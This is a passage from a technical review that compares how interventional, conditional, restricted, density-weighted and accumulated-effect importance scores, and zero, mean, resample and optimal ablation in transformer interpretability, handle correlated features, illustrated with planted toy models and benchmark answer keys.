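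If the rule requires similar scores for applicants of different ages, the same interventional score of zero for age is misleading. The average output rises by 1.6 for each unit of age because credit history acts as a proxy for age, yet an auditor who relied on the interventional score would clear the lender.

Frye and colleagues show how easily this can happen with a neural network trained on 13 features from US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They continued the training with a penalty on any change in the output when the recorded sex was switched. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate on test data. Its interventional score for sex was zero, but its conditional scores resembled those of the original model. They describe this as hidden dependence on sex. In the terms used here, the further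 training removed the model's reliance on the recorded sex but left its predictions associated with sex.

Interventional scores can also hide direct use of the attribute. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the hybrid rows that SHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

Neither score can show whether the lender's use of credit history is legitimate. The lender may have included it because it predicts repayment or because it tracks age. If the function and the data are the same in both cases, as they could be, every score computed from them will also be the same.

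The conditional score is also an awkward measure of how much outcomes differ by age. It gives age only half of the 1.6, and it changes when the auditor lists a copy of a feature. It can also fall when the model begins to use age directly. For example, the model 2·x1 − x2 + x3 subtracts age, and Iooss and Prieur's formula for two correlated features gives x2 a score of 0.36, compared with 1.28 in the base model. The score falls because the new term offsets part of the effect of credit history, so the average output rises by only 0.6 per unit of age. An auditor who used this score to look for direct use of age would rank the two models in the wrong order. Comparing average outputs across ages measures the disparity without these problems, and Chen and colleagues note that a correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

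### Estimating the conditional averages

A simple formula gives the conditional averages for the base model. For linear models with any number of Gaussian features, Chen and colleagues derive a matrix that takes exponential time to compute once and then makes each row's credits quick to calculate. In general, an exact calculation needs an average for every set of known features except the empty and full sets, which is 254 averages per row with eight features and 16,382 with fourteen.

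Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, divide the methods into two broad approaches. One of these, Monte Carlo, draws values for the missing features and runs the model on the completed rows. The draws may come from similar training rows, a fitted distribution such as a Gaussian, or a flexible generative model. Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, for example, use vine copulas, which build up the dependence among many features from pairs of features.

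Regression methods run the model only on real rows, then train a second model to predict its outputs from the known features. The analyst can train one regression for each set of known features or a single one that accepts any set. Even if the regression is poor, these methods never run the model on the impossible inputs that Frye and colleagues object to, whereas a Monte Carlo method avoids such inputs only if its draws respect the correlations.

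Olsen and colleagues found that fitted distributions were usually the most accurate when their assumptions were nearly correct. For data with an unknown distribution, they recommend generative models or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Drawing from similar rows works less well with many features, because few rows match on all of them. Loosening the definition of "similar" includes more rows but weakens the correlations, and once every row counts as similar, the result is the interventional value.

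The correct credits are unknown for real data, so Frye and colleagues compare estimators by the average squared difference between the model's output for a row and the estimated v(S). The conditional average minimises this error, but the minimum is above zero because the features in S rarely determine the output completely. On the drug data, where all features are binary and exact matches are common, the minimum was 0.0436. A regression network scored 0.0441, a generative model 0.0536 and interventional draws 0.0634.

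Training a separate regression for every set of features is often the most accurate option but can take days. Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* by using TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets to make predictions for tables. TabPFN takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without retraining, so the same network can be used for every set of features.

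They first tested it on a smooth model with eight correlated Gaussian features, where the true credits are known. Methods that assumed a Gaussian distribution were the most accurate, and TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. On abalone data with a smooth model, TabPFN reduced the error from the previous best of 1.180 to 1.142. It took four minutes on a graphics processor, while the earlier method needed almost twelve hours on an ordinary processor. Ignoring the correlations gave an error of 9.144.

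TabPFN did worse on models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps. The gap was large for a random forest on wine data, although Olsen and Christensen call the loss of accuracy marginal. Separate random-forest regressions had an error of 0.071, while TabPFN's error ranged from 0.129 to 0.145 depending on the version. Ignoring the correlations also gave an error of 0.145.

### What estimation error does to the credits

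In the base model, the conditional credit of x2 is the correlation times x2. If an analyst fits a Gaussian distribution and estimates the correlation as 0.7 instead of 0.8, the credits of x1 and x2 for the row (1, 1, 0) become 1.3 and 0.7. If the estimate is 0, they become 2 and 0, so a poor estimate can look more faithful to the model than a good one because it gives the unused feature no credit.

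Unlike conditional permutation, conditional Shapley values also don't guarantee that an unused feature gets zero credit. Even an unrelated feature gets a small credit if it happens to be slightly correlated with x1 in the sample.

Gnasso simulated a case where the fitted distribution had the wrong shape. The model was 2·x1 + x2 + x3, and x1 and x2 were more strongly linked at low values than at high ones, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent. The estimated score was about 0.11 too low for x1 and 0.09 too high for x2, and coverage fell to 80 and 88 per cent. The estimates for the independent features had little bias.

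Larger samples can reduce coverage. Using the same model and Gaussian features, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, Gnasso increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 rows. The average estimate for x1 moved closer to the correct value, but the standard deviation of the estimates across samples fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. The reported standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, so coverage dropped from 76 to 46 per cent. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either scoring the correlated features as a group or estimating the uncertainty by bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data.

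## Can one score avoid both errors?

Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every row the data can contain. The function that returns x1 and the function that returns x2 then give the same output on every row, so any score computed only from those outputs must be the same for both functions. If x2 scores zero for the first function, which does not use x2, it must also score zero for the second, which uses only x2.

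Each standard score has a different drawback here. Conditional permutation gives both features a score of zero. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally, so half goes to an unused feature. Ordinary permutation and interventional Shapley values identify the used feature, but only by running the model on rows where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the data.

When the correlation is less than perfect, x1 and x2 differ in some rows, so the proof no longer applies. In principle, a linear regression of the outputs on both features would then show which one the function returns. But the root mean square difference between the two functions' outputs is √(2(1 − ρ)), which falls from 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.14 at 0.99 and 0.04 at 0.999. A score that gives x2 a value of 0 for one function and 1 for the other has to magnify these differences at least 1.6, 7 and 22 times respectively,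 and it may magnify estimation errors too. A compromise that works at 0.8 can therefore still fail at 0.999.

### Keeping the interventional draws near the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the interventional draws but discard the implausible ones. (Blöbaum and Minorics had also made the causal argument for interventional values with Janzing.) Their value function is

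v(S) = E[f(x(S), X(rest)) | (x(S), X(rest)) lies in Z],

where Z is a region of likely inputs, such as the smallest region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. Among value functions that ignore the model's behaviour outside Z, they prove that this one draws its inputs from the distribution closest to the interventional one.

For the planted models, let Z contain every row in which x1 and x2 differ by at most 2. The credits for the row (0.5, 1.5, 0), whose output is 1 in both models, are then:

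| Value function | x1, base | x2, base | x1, modified | x2, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.00 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Restricted to Z | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Conditional | −0.20 | 1.20 | −0.21 | 1.20 |

The restriction removes the jump's effect completely, but x2 now gets about half the credit in the base model, which doesn't use x2. This happens because discarding draws is a form of conditioning. With x2 fixed at 1.5, the method discards every draw of x1 below −0.5. The remaining draws average 0.51 instead of 0, so knowing x2 raises the expected output.

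Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero if Z is a box whose range for each feature covers all the values that feature takes. But such a box also contains every hybrid, so the method discards nothing and returns the ordinary interventional values. They argue that a zero could mislead in other cases, because a function that agrees with the model inside Z may still depend on the feature outside Z. That is a reason to give the base and modified models the same credits, but it does not explain why x2 should get 0.51 in both.

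One experiment used a model that returns x1, with x1 and x2 correlated at 0.85. Among 500 rows, x2 received more credit than x1 in 0 per cent under interventional values, 4 per cent under restricted values and over 30 per cent under conditional values. Adding 5·x2 to the output outside a region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data raised the interventional share to more than half and the restricted share to about 10 per cent. By definition, restricted values depend only on outputs inside that region, so their smaller rise probably reflects errors in estimating it.

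The advantage shrinks as the correlation grows. Taufiq and colleagues found that restricted and conditional values behaved similarly at a correlation of 0.99. In the base model, this happens because the same share of the data fits into a much narrower strip at 0.99 than at 0.8. For the row (1, 1, 0), the restricted credit of x2 rises from 0.28 at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.94 at 0.99, close to the conditional credit of 0.99.

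### Weighting outputs by the density of the data

Instead of discarding unlikely inputs, one can give them less weight. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, define joint baseline Shapley values by

v(S) = f(x(S), b(rest)) × p(x(S), b(rest)),

where b is a fixed baseline row that supplies the missing values and p is the probability density of the data. A variant averages over many baselines. They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms, one of which limits how much a change to the model can matter where the density is low.

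The weighting nearly removes the jump in the modified model. The density at the hybrid pair x1 = 1.5, x2 = −0.9 is 0.07 per cent of the density at the centre of the data, so with the density at the centre set to 1, the jump of 5 adds only 0.004.

An unused feature is guaranteed zero credit only if the density doesn't depend on it either, and the density does depend on a correlated feature. For the base model at (1, 1, 0), with a baseline of zeros, x1 gets 0.82 and x2 gets 0.32. With x1 already included, adding x2 changes the input from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). The output is 2 for both inputs, but the relative density rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and x2 gets credit for that increase.

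The credits therefore apply to the product of output and density, which can differ greatly from the output. Adding 10 to every prediction does not change any feature's effect, but it changes the credits in this example to −1.31 and −1.81. Taufiq and colleagues give a clearer counterexample with two independent Gaussian features and the model exp(x1²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x1, so the variant with many baselines gives no credit to x1 and all of it to x2, which the model does not use.

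Yeh and colleagues also prove that conditional Shapley values do not limit the effect of changes to the model where data are rare, contrary to the view that conditioning protects a score from such changes. The same is true of single-baseline Shapley values, a simple relative of the interventional kind. Conditioning can fail because the known feature values may themselves be rare. In the modified model, the jump is active in 0.16 per cent of all rows, but in about 5 per cent of rows with x1 = 5.

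In an experiment on census data, researchers altered a neural network mainly where data were rare, leaving more than 99 per cent of its test predictions unchanged. One feature's importance fell sharply under interventional values and by more than half under conditional values, but only slightly under joint baseline values. The conditional result partly reflects how they estimated the scores. For their regression estimator, they altered the regression itself instead of the network. Their sampling estimator relies on an estimated density, and errors in that density can cause it to include unlikely inputs.

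How well joint baseline values protect against a change in the model depends on the size of the change. If the jump in the modified model were 5,000 instead of 5, it would add 3.6 to the weighted output at the same hybrid. Taufiq and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, in which the model may change by any amount outside a chosen region. Of the value functions they compare, only the restricted one passes.

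### Sharing the variance in proportion

In the base model, conditional permutation gives the unused x2 a score of zero but understates the importance of x1, while conditional Shapley values account for all the variance but assign some of it to x2. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) describes scores that are zero for unused features and still add up to the full variance.

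They start from the total-effect Sobol index of each set of features, w(A), which is the average output variance that remains when all features outside A are fixed. Like Shapley values, the credits average over the orders in which features can join, but the orders do not count equally. The weight of an order is proportional to 1 divided by the product of w over the sets that form as features join, so orders that begin with small values count more. With two features, the result is simple:

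credit of x1 = w(x1, x2) × w(x1) / (w(x1) + w(x2)).

Each feature's share is thus proportional to its own total-effect index. In the base model, the indices are 1.44 for x1 and 0 for x2, so x1 gets the whole variance of 4 and x2 gets nothing. The independent x3 gets 1. These scores match the marginal method's but require no off-distribution inputs. In the modified model, x1 gets 3.94 and x2 gets 0.10.

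The proof that an unused input gets zero credit assumes that no input is a function of the others. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, both indices are zero and the ratio is undefined. Herin and colleagues extend the definition to such cases, and for the base model their formula gives each feature a credit of 2. The credit of x2 therefore jumps from 0 at every correlation below 1 to 2 when the correlation is exactly 1.

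Estimation error can cause this problem before that limit. Suppose the index of x2 is estimated as 0.01 instead of 0. At a correlation of 0.8, this gives x2 a credit of 0.03. At 0.999, the index of x1 is only 0.008, so the same error gives x2 a credit of 2.2, more than half the variance of 4.

Herin and colleagues tested the score on the Ishigami function, a standard benchmark in sensitivity analysis, with an added fourth input that the function does not use. This input scored zero at every correlation with the first input from −0.99 to 0.99, whereas the two inputs' ordinary Shapley shares became equal near the extremes. But they drew samples from the known conditional distributions, which makes the estimated index of an unused input exactly zero. In a second test, on a simulated robot arm, they had only 2,000 rows and used similar rows instead of conditional draws. These rows differ slightly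 in the features that should stay fixed, so an unused input would usually get a small positive index. The test could not measure the effect of this error because the model uses all eight inputs.

Requiring credits to add up to the variance can also make two influential features look unimportant when their effects offset each other. In the model x1 − x2, with the features correlated at 0.8, the output has a variance of only 0.4, so each feature gets 0.2, although both coefficients have a magnitude of 1 and marginal scoring gives each feature 1. Zhu and Apley reject the requirement for importance scores for this reason.

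Herin and colleagues recommend reading their score alongside the Shapley shares. If a feature has a zero proportional effect and a positive Shapley share, the model does not use it, but it is associated with the model's output. In *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023) applied both measures to software that estimates radiation doses from CT scans and also concluded that they complement each other.

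### Adding up small steps

Zhu and Apley avoid large changes to a feature by adding up many small ones, which they call accumulated local effects. The simplest version of their score works as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that hold equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, set the feature to the interval's lower edge and then to its upper edge, leaving the other features alone, and record the change in the output.
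3. Average the changes within each interval and add the averages from left to right, which gives a curve.
4. Calculate the variance of the curve over the data.

In the base model, every small step in x1 changes the output by twice the step, so the curve for x1 is 2·x1, with a variance of 4 whatever the correlation. The curve for x2 is flat. In the modified model, few rows are close enough to the threshold for a small step to trigger the jump. The table compares the scores with the proportional marginal effects at a correlation of 0.8, assuming very narrow intervals.

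| Model | Proportional: x1 | Proportional: x2 | Accumulated: x1 | Accumulated: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Modified | 3.94 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 0.001 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Of the proposals, this one comes closest to avoiding both errors. It is consistent with the argument about exact copies, because each step changes x1 while x2 stays the same, which moves the row slightly away from the data. The steps are short where rows are dense but longer in the tails. With 1,000 rows and 40 intervals, the lowest interval for a standard Gaussian feature runs from about −3.2 to −2.0.

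Averaging within intervals can hide interactions, since a feature that raises the output in half the rows and lowers it equally in the rest gets a flat curve. Zhu and Apley therefore also define total-effect scores, which join the changes from individual rows into many curves and take the variance across all of them. One version joins changes of the same rank, so the smallest change in one interval connects to the smallest in the next. The other joins changes from rows whose other features are similar.

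In one experiment, 100 neural networks were each trained on a new sample of 200 rows to predict x1 + x2² from two features correlated at about 0.97. The two terms have nearly equal variance. On average, accumulated effects and interventional Shapley values came close to the correct scores, but the Shapley values varied far more between networks. In the most lopsided network, the square roots of the Shapley scores were 0.69 for x1 and 0.005 for x2. The worst case for accumulated effects was 0.20 and 0.38.

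A larger experiment used 10,000 rows and four features. The formula gives x1 and x2 equal importance, partly through an interaction between them, and gives x3 less. It does not use x4. The features x2 and x3 correlate at 0.9. For a neural network, all the scores reproduced this pattern. For a random forest, the square roots of the scores were:

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated effects, similar rows joined | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
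| Accumulated effects, equal ranks joined | 2.17 | 2.14 | 1.77 | 0.21 |
| Permutation importance | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

Both marginal scores put x3 above x2. Joining equal ranks keeps the order right but inflates every score, because it collects the forest's largest random fluctuations in one curve and its smallest in another. Joining similar rows mostly prevents this inflation.

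Zhu and Apley judge the scores against the formula that generated the data, although they say they aim to interpret a fixed model. The forest predicted much less accurately than the network on independently drawn features, so the marginal scores may reflect a real response of the forest to x3 in regions without data.

Accumulated effects leave out that kind of response, and leaving it out is useful when explaining ordinary predictions. But they give x2 a score of only 0.001 in the modified model, so anyone relying on that score would miss the effect of a faulty x2 sensor, which is reflected in ordinary permutation's score of 3.9.

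### Scoring correlated features as a group

All these compromises divide credit between x1 and x2. A group score avoids this by replacing or revealing both features together. In the planted data, the pair is independent of x3, so marginal and conditional scores for the pair agree. In the base model, the pair's Shapley credit is 2·x1 and its permutation score is 8. The permutation score would be the same if the model used x2 instead of x1. The pair's values come from the same row, so no hybrids arise. On an ordinary row, the modified model's Shapley credit for the pair differs from the base model's by only 0.008.

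Group scores can also reveal redundancy. Herin and colleagues prove that a group's total-effect index is zero exactly when the remaining features determine the output. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, each has an index of 0 but the pair has an index of 4. So the output depends on information that only the two copies carry, though the indices cannot show which copy the function uses.

A model can use every feature in a group even when the group's score is low. For the model x1 − x2 at a correlation of 0.99, shuffling the pair together gives a score of 0.04, while shuffling either feature alone gives 2. The group score correctly reflects how little the pair moves ordinary predictions, but it does not show how much the output would change if one input were wrong.

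The analyst also has to decide which features to group together. If x1 and x3 form one group and x2 stands alone, conditional Shapley values again give x2 a credit of 0.8·x2. A rule based on pairwise correlations can leave out a feature that several others predict only jointly, as in the simulation by Khan and colleagues. Very large groups avoid this problem but give little information about individual features.

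## What changes when the correlated features are inside a neural network?

Researchers also score features that a network computes for itself. Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, a set of neurons that processes each word position separately. To score a head, a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons), researchers replace its value, let the later layers run as usual, and record how much the output changes. This is called ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe four common replacements:

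- Zero ablation sets the value to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation copies the value from an unrelated input.
- Counterfactual ablation copies it from an input that matches the original in most respects.

Zero and mean ablation each write a single constant into every row. Resampling is a marginal perturbation, while counterfactual ablation approximates a conditional one. For a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the matched input changes the names but keeps the rest of the sentence. Keeping the wording does not, however, hold the values of the other components fixed.

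Suppose x1 and x2 were the values of two neurons and the planted models were the rest of the network. The rise in loss would then be:

| Replacement | x1, base | x2, base | x1, modified | x2, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Value from an unrelated row | 8 | 0 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Draw given the other features | 2.88 | 0 | 2.88 | 0 |

Replacing x1 with a constant adds no random variation, so in the base model x1 scores half what it does under shuffling. Constants also create off-distribution inputs. With x2 fixed at 0, the jump occurs whenever x1 is above 2 or below −2, which happens in 4.6 per cent of rows. Zero ablation matches mean ablation here only because the features have a mean of 0. If x1 had a mean of 3, setting it to zero would give a score of 40 in the base model, while setting it to its mean would still give 4.

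### Why a conditional draw would change almost nothing

Li and Janson argue that the usual worry about off-distribution inputs makes little sense inside a network, because the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block computes 3,072 neuron values from the same 768 numbers. Replacing one neuron's value therefore almost always produces a combination of values that the network would never compute.

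A true conditional draw would therefore return almost the original value. This is the same shrinkage that affects correlated inputs, taken close to its limit. If the other neurons explained all but 0.1 per cent of x1's variance, x1 would score 0.008 in the base model instead of 8. Conditional permutation would thus rate almost every neuron as unimportant, however heavily the network used it. Counterfactual ablation avoids this only because it conditions on much less.

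### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage, rather than trying to keep the network on-distribution. Deletion removes what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive contradictory signals. Suppose a classifier depends on one component to tell two equally likely inputs apart. If that information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component's value is instead taken from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

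Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, measured against the original model's outputs. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because its loss is an average of the losses from different constants. They attribute any excess over the optimal loss to spoofing. In the base model the best constant for x1 is its mean, so by this account half of x1's shuffling score of 8 is spoofing.

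They scored all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model must name the person who receives the apple. The table compares the methods and gives the loss ratio for the median component.

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
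| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

They also looked for circuits, meaning small sets of components and connections that can perform a task while everything else is ablated. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62 per cent less loss than the best under mean ablation and 88 per cent less than the best under resampling.

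The definition partly guarantees the lower losses, and GPT-2 has no planted answer to compare them with. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimised constant may bring in mechanisms the model did not previously use, although they think this unlikely for complex tasks. The modified model shows how this can happen. The best constant for x1 is about −0.4, which lowers its score from 5.1 to about 4.3. This constant triggers the jump, which is almost never active on real data, in 6.3 per cent of rows, more often than the mean does. Most of those rows have a high x1, so the extra 5 makes up for part of the underestimate.

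### How much the replacement changes the conclusions

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-evaluated the published GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The circuit's discoverers had replaced everything outside it with mean values (mean ablation), and the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Resampling gave systematically lower figures than mean ablation. When Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's original word positions, ablating connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100 per cent.

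In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the circuit preserved 33 per cent of predictions when the other components were zeroed and 3 per cent when they were resampled. Zeroing everything else also removes components that push against the correct answer, so it can make a circuit look better than it is. In Li and Janson's experiment, however, zero ablation was the most damaging method for single components, so there is no simple way to correct for the choice of replacement.

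*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a case where the choice of ablation method determines whether there is an effect. Circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs used to find them. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. The comparison with mean ablation is imperfect because the circuits' shared core, which served as the baseline, had almost no accuracy left in the larger models.

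Other conclusions depend less on the ablation method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They measured how many more points of accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. For circuits made of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 36.1. Both kinds of ablation therefore support their conclusion that only the neuron circuits are specific to a task. Both also replace activations with constants, so these results don't show whether the conclusion would hold under resampling. The circuits themselves depended heavily on the method used to find them, and two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task shared only 23 per cent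 of their combined components.

### Backups and self-repair

A network can also compensate for an ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) summarises the Hydra effect, in which later layers change their behaviour after an attention layer is ablated. This change offsets part of the damage, so the score can greatly understate the ablated layer's importance.

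*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) includes a toy transformer with planted redundancy. Two heads feed an OR gate, which returns 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of their outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If both heads output 1, the gate returns 1, and it falls to 0 only if both heads are set to zero. Two search algorithms found one of the two heads, and a third, which estimates each connection's effect separately, found neither. Here a used feature scores zero without any conditional draw, because the other feature alone keeps the output unchanged.

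*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with this by scoring heads in combination with other ablated heads. ("Conditional" refers to the other ablations, not to a conditional distribution.) The paper tested how well each method identified the backup heads in GPT-2 small, using AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a backup head above a non-backup head (0.5 is chance). Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means and 0.69 with resampling. Co-ablation scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under every replacement rule tested, so ablating heads together mattered more than which values replaced them.

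### Networks with known circuits

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the experimenter knows how the network works. Miller and colleagues used it to show that the correct circuit still depends on the replacement rule. One compiled network computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation changes the output because it removes the position values, but resampling doesn't because it replaces them with identical ones.

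Earlier researchers included this connection in the correct answer but tested search algorithms based on resampling, and these algorithms seemed to miss part of the circuit. Once Miller and colleagues matched the correct answer to the replacement rule and made all three algorithms score connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The function relies on the position values, but only zero ablation changes them.

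Compiled weights are mostly zeros, unlike those of trained networks, so *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 more realistic transformers trained to follow known circuits. The training swapped in activations from other inputs and penalised any change in the output when the swapped component lay outside the circuit. A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant. Setting these components to zero had significant effects, while mean and resample ablation had little or none. This does not show that resampling is the better rule, because the training itself used resampling to define what lay outside the circuit.

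Two other studies plant internal structure but don't compare replacement rules. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect the letters "ab" into networks, one with a joint rule and one with a separate check for each letter. Their outputs are identical, so only interventions inside the networks can tell them apart. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches toy features to the units of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations using a few active units at a time. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of 22 matched units never activated when their feature appeared alone. Ablating them therefore did nothing, which shows that a unit can resemble a planted feature without helping to represent it.

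### Planted pathways that the data never activate

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying single coordinates between activations will eventually produce unnatural combinations unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates. Taufiq and colleagues' guarantee for unused features has the same exception. Grant and colleagues also built a small circuit in which adding the average difference between two classes flips the decision as intended. In one case, the whole effect comes from a unit that is zero on every natural input. That unit plays the same role as the jump in the modified model.

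In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they added units whose activation thresholds were above anything the benchmark prompts produced, so the model's answers to those prompts stayed the same. They then made 1.4 million interventions intended to change the number of a verb or the gender of a pronoun. They ran each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off, which let them identify the successes that depended on the pathways.

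On the pronoun task, the replaced activations tended to lie closer to natural ones in the misleading successes than in the genuine ones. Two measures of this distance had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting the misleading successes. Restricting internal replacements to plausible values may therefore not prevent misleading results, because a plausible value at one layer can still trigger unnatural behaviour in later layers.

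Liu and Chen's own test limits later neurons to their natural ranges and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, which is the same problem that arises with correlated features.

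In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. But the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of the planted cases that involved only unusual combinations, so it could have missed many natural cases of this kind.

### What a direct test would need

Liu and Chen come closest to a test with a known answer, but they do not rank zero, mean and resample ablation. No published experiment seems to plant internal features with a chosen correlation and compare all these replacement rules against known scores.

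The base model suggests a test network whose early layers compute x1 and x2 and whose later layers use only x1. The experimenter would vary the correlation from 0.8 to 0.999 or higher, because correlations between features in trained networks may be near the top of that range. With a known conditional distribution, the test could separate the effect of a rule from errors in estimating the distribution. Other versions could add a backup for x1, a component that never varies, and the jump from the modified model. Each version would need a separate correct answer for each type of replacement. Otherwise, the test would favour whichever rule its designer had used to define the circuit.

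The design must also specify which variables the conditional draw holds fixed. If x1 is spread over many neurons, as features in trained networks often are, the rest of the layer will determine its value almost exactly, even if its correlation with x2 is only 0.8. Conditioning on the other neurons would then give x1 a score near zero, while conditioning on x2 and x3 would give it 2.88.

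## How should a benchmark with planted correlated features judge the scores?

A benchmark compares importance scores with an answer key, the list of values its designer treats as correct. For an additive model with independent features, the usual keys divide credit in the same way. When the planted features are correlated, the keys differ, and the choice of key largely determines which score ranks best.

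Suppose the target is 2·x1 + x3 plus independent noise. A designer could use any of four keys:

- The coefficient key gives each feature its squared coefficient times its variance.
- The unique-information key gives it the rise in error when the best possible predictor has to do without it.
- The shared-information key gives it the variance it adds to what is already explained, averaged over all orders in which features can become known.
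- The standalone key gives it the variance it explains by itself.

The keys and scores have different scales, so the table shows each as percentages of its total. The last three columns show misplaced credit, the percentage that would have to move between features for the score to match the key. "Marginal" covers both permutation importance (8, 0 and 2) and the variance of the interventional Shapley credits (4, 0 and 1).

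| Answer key | x1 | x2 | x3 | Marginal | Conditional permutation | Conditional Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 21 | 26 |
| Unique information | 59% | 0% | 41% | 21 | 0 | 26 |
| Shared information | 54% | 26% | 20% | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Standalone information | 53% | 34% | 13% | 34 | 34 | 8 |

Each zero follows from algebra because, on this model, the score and the key are the same quantity up to a constant factor. Getting a zero in a benchmark therefore confirms only that the software works. That check is still worth making, since Lee and colleagues used their hand-written networks to find an implementation discrepancy in a popular library of attribution methods.

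### Keys taken from the model

Most of the tabular tests in XAI-Units measure the mean squared error between a method's credits and the correct ones. None is designed to test the effect of correlation. If the inputs to a weighted sum were correlated and the correct credits were defined as coefficient × value, interventional Shapley values would have no error. Conditional Shapley values would have a mean squared error of 0.43 on the base model, even if they used the exact conditional distribution.

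One of these tests also shows that reading off the weights can give the wrong key. In a classifier, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class, and this amount cancels when the network converts the scores to probabilities. These features have nonzero weights but never affect a prediction.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction, and build their answer key from the latter. They define a component's correct importance as the model's output for a row minus its output after the component is removed. The idea comes from a set of synthetic bird images with removable beaks and wings, and they extend it to binary images, tables and time series. Because the key is computed by querying the model, it applies to trained models as well as hand-written ones, including models that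 rely on spurious correlations.

With correlated features, however, removing a feature can itself create an off-distribution input. For example, the modified model outputs 3.9 for the row (2.2, 1.3, −0.5). If removing a feature means setting it to its mean of 0, removing x1 lowers the output to −0.5, so x1 has an importance of 4.4. Removing x2 widens the gap between x1 and x2 to 2.2, which triggers the jump and raises the output to 8.9. By this key, x2 has an importance of −5, larger in magnitude than that of x1. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues intend their synthetic settings to avoid such artefacts, but this is hard to do when two columns nearly determine each other.

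Removing one component at a time also gives a score of zero to each of two features when either is enough on its own, as with the heads feeding the OR gate. If the benchmark treated those zeros as correct, a Shapley value that gives each feature half the credit would count as wrong.

### Keys taken from the data

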